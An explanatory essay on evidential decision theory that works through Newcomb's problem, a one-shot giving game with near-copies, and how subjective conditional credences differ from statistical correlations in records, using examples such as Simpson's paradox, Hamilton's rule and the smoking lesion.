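# Subjective Credences or Statistical Correlations: What Evidential Decision Theory Says About Cooperating With Other Agents

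## Evidential decision theory and the choice to cooperate

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one that would be the best news, meaning the one a person would be most pleased to learn she was about to perform. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), holds that the rational act is the one she expects to cause the best results. The two theories agree about most choices, since an act is usually good news because it helps to cause something good. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Cooperation can be such an act. If two people think alike and must decide separately whether to help each other, one person's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too, although it has no effect on what the other does.

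Richard Jeffrey set out EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Critics have often objected that under EDT people would act on correlations in past data. Its defenders have answered that EDT uses only the chooser's degrees of belief at the moment of choice.

### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A conditional credence, written P(B | A), is her degree of belief in B supposing that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard definition of P(B | A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

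One of the encyclopedia's examples is a coin of unknown bias. Somebody thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Her credence that the second toss will land heads is 0.5, but it is 0.68 on the supposition that the first toss lands heads and 0.32 on the supposition that it lands tails. These credences differ because the first toss is evidence about the bias, which affects both tosses. The first toss does not influence the second.

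Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is given the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calculates it for a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 and failing −8; if she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying −0.6. The student might instead reason that she should not study, because not studying is better whether she passes or fails. That argument ignores how much likelier she is to pass if she studies.

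EDT builds this correction into its formula, by weighting each outcome with the credence in it conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(outcome | A) · U(outcome)

V(A) is the value of the act A, U(outcome) is the utility of an outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes of A. In *Decision*, a later restatement of his theory, Jeffrey calls V(A) the desirability of A. He treats options as propositions, so choosing an option means making a proposition true. He notes that the same scale also ranks propositions nobody can choose. For example, a person can prefer sunshine tomorrow to rain while knowing that she cannot affect the weather. V therefore measures how welcome the news of A would be, and its definition does not mention causes.

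### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person sees two boxes. One is transparent and holds £1,000. The other is opaque. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. The night before, a very reliable predictor put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take it alone, and left it empty if the prediction was that she would take both. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, she is 95% confident that the prediction matches her choice, whichever choice she makes, and she values money in proportion to its amount. Then:

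V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. A causal theorist objects to the weights. In the version of CDT that the philosopher David Lewis proposed, the formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(A and K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend, causally, on what she does now. The weight on each K is her plain credence in it, and it is the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem the money is already in the opaque box or already absent. Let q be her credence that it is there. One box has an expected utility of 1,000,000q, and both boxes have 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both comes out £1,000 ahead for every value of q, so the reliability of the predictor drops out of the comparison.

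Other causal theorists keep the form of Jeffrey's formula but change the kind of supposition. The textbook chapter illustrates the difference with the German atomic programme. If Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped their use, perhaps sabotage, since nobody used them. But if Germany had acquired them, Hitler would probably have used them. EDT uses the first kind of supposition, which adds a fact to what one already believes, and CDT uses the second.

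Philosophers have been arguing about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One-boxers argue that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies for the two-boxers that they never had a million to choose, because their opaque boxes were empty before they made up their minds. A friend who could see into the opaque box would also advise taking both, whatever was in it. Lewis admits that a one-boxer can consistently reject his reply, and calls the result a standoff. In *Causal decision theory*, however, Lewis (1988) praises Jeffrey's theory as simple and elegant but charges it with "an irrational policy of managing the news".

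### A giving game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such games at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the usual story has two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives a gentler example. Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each may keep their own cap or give it to the other. Each is better off keeping their cap whatever the other does, but both would prefer a swap to no exchange.

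The arithmetic becomes very simple if we replace the caps with money. Each player may pay an amount c to give the other player b, where b > c > 0. A player who pays cooperates, and one who keeps the money defects. The players choose once, separately, with no later round in which to reward or punish each other. Biologists study this game as the "donation game", which *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* describes as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. The chooser's payoffs are as follows.

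| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | b − c | −c |
| I defect | b | 0 |

Suppose that the chooser cares only about her own payoff, and values it in proportion to its size. If she cooperates she pays c for certain and receives b if the other player cooperates. If she defects she pays nothing and, again, receives b if the other player cooperates. The EDT formula gives

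V(cooperate) = P(the other cooperates | I cooperate) · b − c

V(defect) = P(the other cooperates | I defect) · b

Subtract the second line from the first, and write Δ for the difference between the two conditional credences:

Δ = P(the other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(the other cooperates | I defect)

V(cooperate) − V(defect) = Δ · b − c

Δ is the evidential dependence of the other player's choice on the chooser's own, in her credences at the time she chooses. An agent who follows EDT therefore cooperates exactly when **Δ > c/b**. (When Δ equals c/b the two acts tie.)

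If c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is 1/3. Suppose the chooser's credence that the other will cooperate is 0.75 if she cooperates herself and 0.25 if she defects. Then Δ is 0.5, which is above the threshold. Cooperating has an expected value of 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 and defecting has an expected value of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so cooperating is better by 0.5.

With the same stakes, EDT's recommendation depends only on the gap between the two credences, not on how likely the partner is to cooperate overall. Suppose the chooser expects her partner to cooperate with probability 0.95 if she cooperates and 0.90 if she defects. EDT favours defection, by 2.70 to 1.85, even though the partner is very likely to cooperate either way. Now suppose she has a much less cooperative partner, who will cooperate with probability 0.40 if she cooperates and will certainly defect if she defects. EDT then favours cooperation,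 by 0.2 to 0.

The rule is this simple because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the other player does, which isn't true of every prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook chapter's version with prison terms, staying silent adds one year to a prisoner's sentence if the partner is silent and three years if the partner confesses, so the chooser needs both conditional credences, not just the difference between them. The argument still runs in the same direction. If each prisoner is 80% confident that the other will do as she does, she expects 2.4 years from silence and 4 from confessing, so EDT favours silence.

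For a causal theorist, Δ has no bearing on any of these choices. She can't influence the other player's decision, so she assigns it the same probability whether she is evaluating cooperation or defection. Let q now be her unconditional credence that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is worth qb − c and defecting is worth qb, so defecting is better by c. She can grant that Δ is 0.5, or 0.99, and still defect. She accepts that her cooperation is evidence about the other player but denies that such evidence is a reason to cooperate.

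### A near-copy as partner

Δ will be large if the chooser believes that the other player decides as she does. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, used this thought to argue that the two puzzles are really one. In his version each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and a prisoner who declines the thousand causes the partner to receive a million. This is the giving game with c = $1,000 and b = $1,000,000. (The thousand that each player starts out able to keep adds the same sum to every payoff, so it makes no difference.)

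He argues by removing inessential details from Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could be used to predict the choice. Running a replica of the chooser through a replica of her situation would be such a process, even if the replica of her were a poor one. The most readily available replica of a person facing a choice is another person facing the same choice, and the other prisoner is such a person.

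Lewis also worked out how accurate a replica has to be for EDT to recommend declining the thousand. He takes the average of two conditional credences: that the other will match the chooser if she takes the thousand, and that the other will match her if she declines it. EDT recommends declining when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the value of the thousand to the value of the million. This is equivalent to the rule Δ > c/b, because the average is always (1 + Δ)/2 and r is c/b. With Lewis's stakes, the average has to exceed only 0.5005, so the partner need only be a slightly better guide than a coin toss to the chooser's own decision. With c = 1 and b = 3, it has to exceed two thirds, which is much more to expect of a stranger.

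With a near-copy, Δ is well above either threshold. If the chooser is 95% confident of a match whichever option she chooses, Δ is 0.9, and at the smaller stakes cooperating is worth 1.85 and defecting 0.15. With a perfect copy, Δ is 1. She is then certain that both players will do the same thing, so she compares mutual cooperation, worth 2, with mutual defection, worth 0.

Lewis himself would defect however alike the partners were and however sure they were of deciding alike. He reasons that each will either receive the million or not, and in either case is a thousand dollars better off for having taken the thousand. He also thinks the comparison shows that Newcomb's problem is not too outlandish to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But Δ need not be large in these common dilemmas. Most people who face one have a partner who is far from being a copy of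 them, and they have to judge how far.

Jeffrey came to doubt that this judgment would remain stable long enough to settle the choice. He considers two prisoners, Alma and Boris, who think alike and face stakes that put the threshold for Δ at 10%. He argues that as Alma deliberates and discovers which way she leans, she learns about the trait she shares with Boris, and her conditional credences about him shift. He concludes that it is implausible to rank her acts by their initial values, but he does not conclude, as a causal theorist would, that she ought to confess.

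Evolutionary biologists use an inequality of the same form, and they treat the number corresponding to Δ as something to measure. According to Hamilton's rule, as stated in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, natural selection favours cooperation if rb > c, where r is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. For full siblings r is 1/2, the same value as Δ in the worked example above. But r describes how a population pairs off, whereas Δ describes one person's credences about one partner. She may have no population to count, or several that yield different values, so we still need to ask where Δ should come from.

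## Correlation in a record and dependence in a person's credences

Suppose that somebody has kept a record of several thousand plays of the giving game, listing each player's choice next to the partner's. Anyone can use the record to work out how often the partners of cooperators cooperated, and how often the partners of defectors did. The gap between these frequencies is the statistical correlation in the record:

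R = freq(partner cooperated | player cooperated) − freq(partner cooperated | player defected)

This is the formula for Δ with frequencies in place of credences, and R and Δ sometimes have the same value. But everyone who counts correctly gets the same R from a record, whatever they believe about human nature. Two people who have read the same record can still have different values of Δ for the same partner, and a person's Δ can change while the record stays the same.

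R has no definite value until someone specifies a reference class, the group of past cases to count. Its value may be different for plays between neighbours than for plays between strangers. R is also undefined if the record contains no defectors, since there are then no partners of defectors to count. Δ needs no reference class. The chooser only has to give some credence to each of her own options and have a view about how likely her partner is to cooperate given each one.

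When Δ is zero, the partner's choice is probabilistically independent of the chooser's. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines this kind of independence relative to a probability function, so B is independent of A in someone's credences if P(B | A) equals P(B) in those credences. A question about whether two players' choices are independent therefore has to specify a probability function. The choices can be independent in one player's credences, dependent in the other's and correlated in the record without anyone having made a mistake. Causal independence, which the textbook defines separately, is not relative to a probability function, because it concerns whether one player's choice influences the other's.

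### How frequencies enter credences

A frequency is often the best guide to a credence. If the chooser knows only that her partner belongs to a group in which 70% of people cooperate, she should be about 70% confident that he will cooperate. Philosophers call this step direct inference. It takes the share of a class that has some feature as the credence one should have that a given member has it.

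To get Δ from a record, the chooser has to make two direct inferences. She first supposes that she cooperates, counts herself among the recorded players who cooperated, and takes the frequency with which their partners cooperated as her credence that her own partner cooperates. Then she supposes that she defects and does the same with the players who defected. If both inferences are sound, Δ equals R. Besides an assumption about her partner, the inferences require that she be a typical member of the recorded population, so that her cooperating would be the same sort of evidence as theirs was.

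Any case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in them can differ. This is the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. UC Davis' lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox* (2022) give a medical example. Researchers surveyed women in Whickham, near Newcastle upon Tyne, in the early 1970s and checked twenty years later who was still alive. Of the smokers, 24% had died, compared with 31% of the women who had never smoked. Few of the women over 65 at the first survey smoked, and many of these older women had died by the second, so the overall figures make smoking look protective. Someone judging the prospects of a smoker known to be 40 should compare her with other women of about that age.

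Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible up to a point, because a narrower class reflects more of what a person knows about the case. But the class of people who resemble a given partner in every known respect usually contains only that partner. Sometimes neither of two classes is narrower than the other. For example, a chooser paired with a nurse who plays poker may know how often nurses cooperate and how often poker players do, and there may be no statistics on poker-playing nurses. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that Reichenbach's principle faces formidable problems.

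A more general requirement, which philosophers associate with Rudolf Carnap, is that a person's credences should reflect her total evidence, meaning everything she knows that bears on the question. Only some of this evidence will be frequencies. If the partner remarked this morning that he was ashamed of having defected last time, the chooser should take that into account, even though the record probably doesn't include such remarks. On the standard account of learning, when she learns a fact E and nothing else, her new credence in B should be her old credence in B conditional on E.

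*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem was never really a problem. On this view, people construct probabilities by building models, and observed frequencies are strongly connected with the results but don't determine them. Two mortality tables can give different ratios for the same person, and even deciding which features of the person to consider does not by itself determine the prediction.

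In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies to Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed that doctors should interpret the probabilities they assign to individual patients as credences, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan argues that this proposal does not solve the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations matter in the individual case.

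Devanesan's point also applies to the giving game. Δ can be defined without a reference class, but a chooser who wants a reasonable value of Δ still has to judge which facts about herself and her partner are relevant. Working with credences lets her weigh all of those facts together instead of picking one class and discarding whatever it leaves out.

### Confidence without a record

There may also be no suitable class to pick. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory*, a short book defending EDT, gives the example of estimating the probability that the horse Red Cadeaux would win the 2011 Melbourne Cup. Nobody could count his earlier wins in the race, because he had never run in it, and he had never run against Dunaden, one of the other runners. He had run in other races, but the conditions and opposition had varied widely.

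A person can nevertheless be 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win. Roughly, this means she would be as happy with a ticket that pays $1 if the horse wins as with one that pays $1 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 75 red and 25 white balls. Ahmed credits a 1926 paper by Frank Ramsey with showing how to measure confidence. In Ahmed's example, the bettor is 75% confident in Red Cadeaux and 25% confident in Dunaden. A successful bet on Red Cadeaux is worth 8 to him, a successful bet on Dunaden is worth 10, and a losing bet is worth 0. Betting on Red Cadeaux therefore has an expected value of 6, and betting on Dunaden 2.5. The bettor may have considered the horses' other races when forming his opinion, but the calculation uses no frequencies.

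Ahmed formally defines credence as a function that gives each proposition a number, subject to three rules. No number is negative, a proposition that is true in every possible case gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of the credences in each. A bettor who was 75% confident in Dunaden would satisfy these rules equally well. EDT would not correct her confidence either. Ahmed compares decision theory to a machine that takes in what a person thinks and wants and puts out a recommendation, so someone who is foolishly confident in a horse will get a recommendation based on that confidence.

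Conditional credences can also come from a view about how things work. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person choosing between two parties wants to avoid Bob, who wants to be wherever she is. There is a 50% chance that Bob will find out where she is going and follow her. Otherwise he will pick a party at random. She can work out her credences from this without any record of Bob's movements. Her credence that Bob will be at the first party should be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if she goes there, and 0.25 if she goes to the second. The difference is 0.5, which is the chance that he finds out where she is going.

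### Two towns

An example with very simple numbers shows how far Δ and R can come apart. In town A everyone cooperates with probability 0.9, independently of everyone else. In town B everyone cooperates with probability 0.1, again independently. People play only against others from their own town. If each town has 1,000 players, and the frequencies match the probabilities exactly, the record looks like this:

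| | Town A | Town B | Both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who cooperated | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, partner cooperated | 810 (90%) | 10 (10%) | 820 (82%) |
| Players who defected | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Of these, partner cooperated | 90 (90%) | 90 (10%) | 180 (18%) |

In the pooled record, R is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Within either town, R is zero because a player's choice is independent of the partner's. The pooled correlation arises entirely because cooperators mostly live in town A, where partners are generous.

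With stakes of c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold for Δ is 1/3. A chooser who knows that she lives in town A is 90% confident that her partner will cooperate if she cooperates, and equally confident that he will if she defects, so her Δ is 0. Her expected value is 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 from cooperating and 2.7 from defecting, so she should defect according to EDT. If she knows instead that she lives in town B, the values are −0.7 and 0.3, and she should again defect.

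Now consider a chooser who has read the same record but does not know which town she is in. Perhaps she has lost her memory. She thinks either town equally likely, and she regards herself as a typical resident of whichever it is. For her, cooperating would be evidence about where she lives. Of the 1,000 recorded cooperators 900 live in town A, so on the supposition that she cooperates she is 90% confident that she is in town A, and on the supposition that she defects she is only 10% confident of it. Therefore

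P(the other cooperates | I cooperate) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(the other cooperates | I defect) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Her Δ is 0.64. Cooperating is worth 0.82 × 3 − 1 = 1.46 and defecting is worth 0.54, so under EDT she should cooperate. If a passer-by then tells her the name of the town, her Δ drops to 0 and she should defect, whichever name she hears. The town screens off her choice from her partner's, meaning that once she knows the town, her own choice gives her no further evidence about his.

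Partial knowledge gives values in between. If she starts out 90% confident that she is in town A, her Δ is about 0.39, which is still high enough for cooperation. At 95%, it is about 0.25, which is too low. The recommendation changes at a little over 92%, so she can have fairly strong evidence about where she lives and still be advised to cooperate.

Ignorance of the town is not sufficient for a high Δ, however. Imagine a visitor from abroad whose host tossed a coin last night to decide which town to drive her to. She doesn't know where she is, but she has no reason to think that people like her are commoner in one town than the other, and so her choice is no evidence about the town. She is 50% confident that her partner will cooperate whatever she does, and with a Δ of 0 she should defect. The assumption that the chooser is typical is essential to the figure of 0.64, and an actual resident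 might doubt it too, for instance because she already knows how inclined she is to cooperate. (Whether such self-knowledge would reveal her town is a question for the tickle defence.)

A causal theorist would defect in all of these cases. She would see the pooled record as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Defectors do better by 1 in each town, but cooperators do better by 0.92 in the two towns combined.

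Chater, Vlaev and Grinberg (2008), in *A New Consequence of Simpson's Paradox*, produced the same effect in a computer simulation and four experiments, with different versions of the prisoner's dilemma in place of the towns. Some versions encourage cooperation more than others, so both players tended to cooperate in those versions and defect in the rest. People therefore earned more on average when they cooperated, although defecting pays more in every game. Chater and colleagues found that this higher average can sustain cooperation.

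The UC Davis slides illustrate the effect with 120 rounds of a game. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and when the players differ, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both cooperate in 50 rounds, both defect in 50, and they differ in 20, cooperating earns 4.17 on average and defecting earns 3.67. If all four combinations of choices were equally common, cooperating would earn 2.5 on average and defecting would earn 5.

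A player who repeats whichever choice has had the highest average payoff will learn to cooperate from the 120 rounds. An agent who follows EDT will defect after the same rounds if she can tell how much her present game encourages cooperation and thinks that nothing else connects the players' choices, because her Δ is then zero.

### A first meeting with a near-copy

Δ can also be larger than R. Suppose an inventor builds a machine that duplicates people and tries it for the first time on a volunteer. The volunteer and her duplicate wake in identical rooms, where each reads the same sheet explaining the giving game and must choose once. Nobody has ever played against a duplicate. The only records are of strangers playing each other, and in those records R is zero.

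The volunteer believes there is a 90% chance that her duplicate will reason as she does and make the same choice, whatever that choice is. In the remaining cases, she thinks, some small disturbance will make their reasoning diverge, and the duplicate is as likely to cooperate as to defect. Her credence that the duplicate will cooperate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 if she cooperates and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if she defects, so Δ is 0.9. The arithmetic is the same as in the exercise about Bob, with shared reasoning in place of his finding out, although here neither player influences the other.

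She still needs evidence for the figure of 0.9. She may know that she usually gives the same answer when she returns to a problem the next day, and that the duplicate has her memories and temperament. Some of this evidence may consist of frequencies, but none of it shows how often duplicates match each other. The record of strangers is the wrong one to use because it leaves out the most important fact about her partner, which is that the partner is her duplicate.

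Another volunteer with the same information might judge that close decisions often depend on trivial things, such as a noise in the corridor, and put the chance of shared reasoning at only 30%. Her Δ would be 0.3, slightly below the threshold of 1/3, so under EDT she should defect. Because there is no record of duplicates, the two volunteers can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about what to do. The same applies to ordinary resemblance. The textbook's prisoner, who is 80% confident that a partner much like her will match her choice, has a Δ of 0.6 without a history of earlier prisoners.

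### Correlated pairing in evolution

In evolutionary biology, a strategy's expected fitness depends on actual frequencies rather than on anyone's credences. Brian Skyrms connected this to Jeffrey's theory in a 1994 paper, *Darwin Meets "The Logic of Decision"*, and *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms 2002) applies the connection to the evolution of altruism. Skyrms imagines a large population whose members meet in pairs to play a game, with payoffs in Darwinian fitness. If the pairs form at random, a strategy's expected fitness is its average payoff against each strategy, weighted by how common that strategy is in the population. The weights are the same for every strategy, much as the causal theorist's weights are the same for every act.

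If the pairs do not form at random, these weights are wrong. A biologist has to weight each payoff by how often players of the strategy in question actually meet each opponent:

Fitness(B) = Σ pr(A | B) · Fit(B against A)

Here pr(A | B) is the proportion of B-players whose partner plays A, and Fit(B against A) is the fitness of B against such a partner. The formula is Jeffrey's, with pairing frequencies instead of credences and fitness instead of utility.

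Skyrms derives Hamilton's rule by comparing random and correlated pairing. Under random pairing, cooperators and defectors receive the benefit equally often, so defectors are ahead by the cost of cooperating. Under correlated pairing, cooperators receive the benefit more often than under random pairing, by pr(C | C) − pr(C), and defectors receive it less often, by pr(D | D) − pr(D). These differences sum to pr(C | C) − pr(C | D), which is R. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors when R times the benefit exceeds the cost, as Hamilton's rule states.

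One of his examples, which he takes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, involves siblings. Two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and when the siblings differ, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Cooperating therefore has a cost of 1 to the cooperator and a benefit of 2 to the sibling. If cooperation is new and rare, and comes from a dominant gene, half the siblings of cooperators cooperate and almost none of the siblings of defectors do. R is therefore 1/2, which equals the ratio of cost to benefit, and both strategies have a fitness of 2.

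This result holds regardless of why cooperators meet each other. Hamilton notes that they may be relatives, they may recognise one another, or a gene for altruism may also affect where its carriers prefer to live. The two towns can serve as a biological example of the last case. Suppose that cooperating is an inherited trait carried by 90% of the players in town A and 10% of those in town B, and that each player leaves offspring in proportion to 5 plus her payoff in the giving game. Cooperators make up half of the combined population at the start and about 54% of the next generation. Their share falls within each town, from 90% to about 89% in town A and from 10% to about 8% in town B, but it rises overall because town A, where most of them live, grows faster.

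A resident of town A who knows where she lives has a Δ of zero, so under EDT she should defect, even in a generation in which cooperation is spreading. The two findings are consistent because the fitness of cooperation is an average over all its carriers, in both towns. But a chooser has to act on what she knows about her own case, and she may know a good deal that distinguishes it from the average. Skyrms remarks that in evolutionary game theory "the real players are the strategies", which persist while individuals come and go. Hamilton's rule can hold even for organisms that have no credences.

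Ahmed separates normative decision theory, which advises people what to do, from descriptive decision theory, which predicts what they will do, and he notes that a failed prediction need not discredit the advice. A successful prediction need not show that the advice is right, either. Hamilton's rule identifies the fitter strategy, but concluding that a particular person should cooperate requires two further premises, that her conditional credences match the pairing frequencies and that EDT is right to base her choice on those credences. The amnesiac in the two towns satisfies the first premise, because she has no information that sets her apart from the recorded players. A causal theorist can accept all of Skyrms's mathematics and still reject the second premise.

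The decline of cooperation in a population also does not show that a chooser should defect. If pairs form at random, R is zero and natural selection favours defectors, but a member who knows she has met her own duplicate can still have a Δ of 0.9.

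## The charge that the theory acts on past correlations

In the two towns, a resident who knows where she lives should defect under EDT, even though the cooperators in the pooled record had much more generous partners than the defectors did. Many critics would expect EDT to advise her to cooperate, because they take it to recommend whatever has gone along with good results in the past. Their charge has three premises and a conclusion:

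1. EDT ranks acts by P(outcome | act).
2. P(outcome | act) is the frequency of the outcome among people who have performed the act.
3. Such a frequency depends partly on what the act causes and partly on what sort of people perform it.
4. So EDT gives bad advice when the people who perform an act differ from everyone else in ways that affect the outcome.

Jeffrey's formula does use P(outcome | act), and nobody disputes that frequencies reflect selection as well as causation. The disagreement is over whether P(outcome | act) has to be a frequency among past actors.

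Some academic work encourages the idea that evidential decision theory (EDT) acts on past correlations. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) describes EDT as judging an act by how strongly it correlates statistically with desirable outcomes. Sjölander notes that many authors mean the expectations in EDT's formula to be subjective, and adds a variable to represent the agent's own model of the world. But that model still describes how people in some population fare, on average, when they perform the act. An agent could estimate that average perfectly and still have good reason to think her own case is different.

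*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the data a person would need to apply each theory. For CDT, she could run a randomised trial, in which chance determines what each participant does. For EDT, she need only watch similar agents face the same decision and record what they observed, what they chose and how they fared. This procedure is more careful than the charge suggests, since it compares the chooser only with similar agents who had made the same observations, whereas most records don't include what people knew when they chose.

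### The smoking lesion

The standard example is a hypothetical case in which smoking does not cause cancer. In the version in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), the chooser believes that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. The chooser would enjoy smoking, and the question is whether she should.

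*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works through a version with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking is worth 5 and cancer −100. People with the gene have an 80% chance of cancer and people without it have a 20% chance. In the population, 75% of smokers have the gene, compared with 10% of non-smokers. If the chooser adopts these percentages as her credences, she gets

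P(cancer | I smoke) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

P(cancer | I do not smoke) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Smoking then has an expected utility of 5 − 65 = −60 and not smoking has −26, so under EDT she should not smoke. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same verdict with different utilities. This verdict looks like a mistake, because smoking leaves her better off by 5 whether or not she has the gene. If she has it, her expected utility is −75 if she smokes and −80 if she doesn't. If she lacks it, the figures are −15 and −20.

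The calculation relies on 0.75 and 0.1 being the chooser's own credences. If we leave those two numbers open, it becomes

V(smoke) − V(do not smoke) = 5 − 60 × [P(gene | I smoke) − P(gene | I do not smoke)]

This has the same form as the rule for the giving game. Under EDT she should smoke unless the difference in brackets is more than 1/12, or about 8 percentage points. In the population the difference is 65 points. The critics assume the difference in her own credences must also be 65 points, but she might think her choice would reveal much less about her genes.

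### Records of an HIV treatment

Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, made the charge on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, with a medical example. Doctors tend to give HAART, a combination of HIV drugs, to patients who are already very sick, so patients on HAART can die more often than other patients even if the treatment saves lives. The comments on *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, contain a simpler version of the objection.

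In Shpitser's full example, doctors have two opportunities to give the drug. The first time, they choose patients at random. Later, they check each patient's vital signs to decide who gets it the second time. The patient's underlying health, which nobody records, affects both the vital signs and survival. Shpitser allows an unlimited number of records, so small samples are not the problem.

He gave no figures, but invented ones show the difficulty. Suppose that 1,000 patients get the drug the first time and 1,000 do not. Afterwards, 400 of those who got the drug have poor vital signs, as do 600 of those who did not. At the second opportunity, doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with poor signs and 10% of those with good signs. The patients who had the drug both times or neither time then fare as follows.

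| | Poor signs | Good signs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug both times | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Of these, died | 144 (40%) | 3 (5%) | 147 (35%) |
| Drug neither time | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| Of these, died | 42 (70%) | 54 (15%) | 96 (23%) |

As Shpitser understands EDT, a doctor who follows it compares 35% with 23%, withholds the drug, and loses patients it could have saved. He challenged EDT's defenders to derive the right answer from EDT without borrowing from causal theory.

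### Whether the chooser is a typical case

Defenders of EDT reject the second premise because a chooser's credence has to match the frequency only if she is a typical case. She usually has reason to think she is not, since she knows things about herself and her situation that past actors did not know about themselves and theirs.

A LessWrong post from July 2013 on selection bias and reference classes develops this reply. Suppose that people who throw away expensive things tend to be rich. It would be silly for someone to throw away her watch in the hope of learning that she is rich. Her bank balance hasn't changed, and she knows she is considering this only because she heard about the correlation. According to the post, if she expects good news from throwing the watch away, she has updated her beliefs incorrectly by treating herself as a random member of the group who throw such things away.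 She should correct the update, and she can then keep choosing by conditional credences.

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they use records to advise someone. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, distinguishes three situations: someone intervenes to give a treatment, someone intervenes to withhold it, or patients and doctors choose as they normally would. Most records come from people choosing normally, but the decision-maker wants to compare the two interventions. She can use the records only if she can justify an assumption linking them to her own case. The simplest such assumption is that people who get the treatment fare equally well however they came to get it, and Dawid warns that this will often be hard to justify.

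Dawid's justifications use exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) defines a sequence of observations as exchangeable if its probability stays the same however the observations are ordered. If a decision-maker considers her own case exchangeable with the recorded ones, swapping it with one of them would not change any of her probabilities. Dawid is not defending EDT, and assigns no probability to the decision-maker's own act, so Jeffrey's formula has nothing to condition on. Still, the critics' second premise is that she may always treat the recorded cases as being like hers, and Dawid shows how much she would have to argue for first.

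The 2013 post also argues that EDT's supposed advice not to smoke would undermine itself. Suppose everyone follows EDT, nobody knows whether they have the lesion, and everyone takes the population frequencies as their credences. Then everyone abstains, so there are no smokers to produce the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Any smokers in the record either didn't follow EDT or knew whether they had the lesion, so they are poor evidence of what smoking would indicate about an EDT follower who doesn't know. If the agents compare themselves only with each other, smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, and they lose their reason to abstain.

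This is a good argument against copying the frequency, but it doesn't establish what the chooser's credences should be. If nobody like her has ever smoked, the frequency of the lesion among smokers like her is undefined, and she still needs a view about what her smoking would indicate. She might think that anyone who smoked in such a world must have had an unusually strong urge, which the lesion could explain. The correlation will also survive in a mixed population where few people follow EDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* discusses the claim that any realistic lesion must promote smoking just as much among people who don't know that smoking is evidence of it. Those people could sustain the correlation indefinitely.

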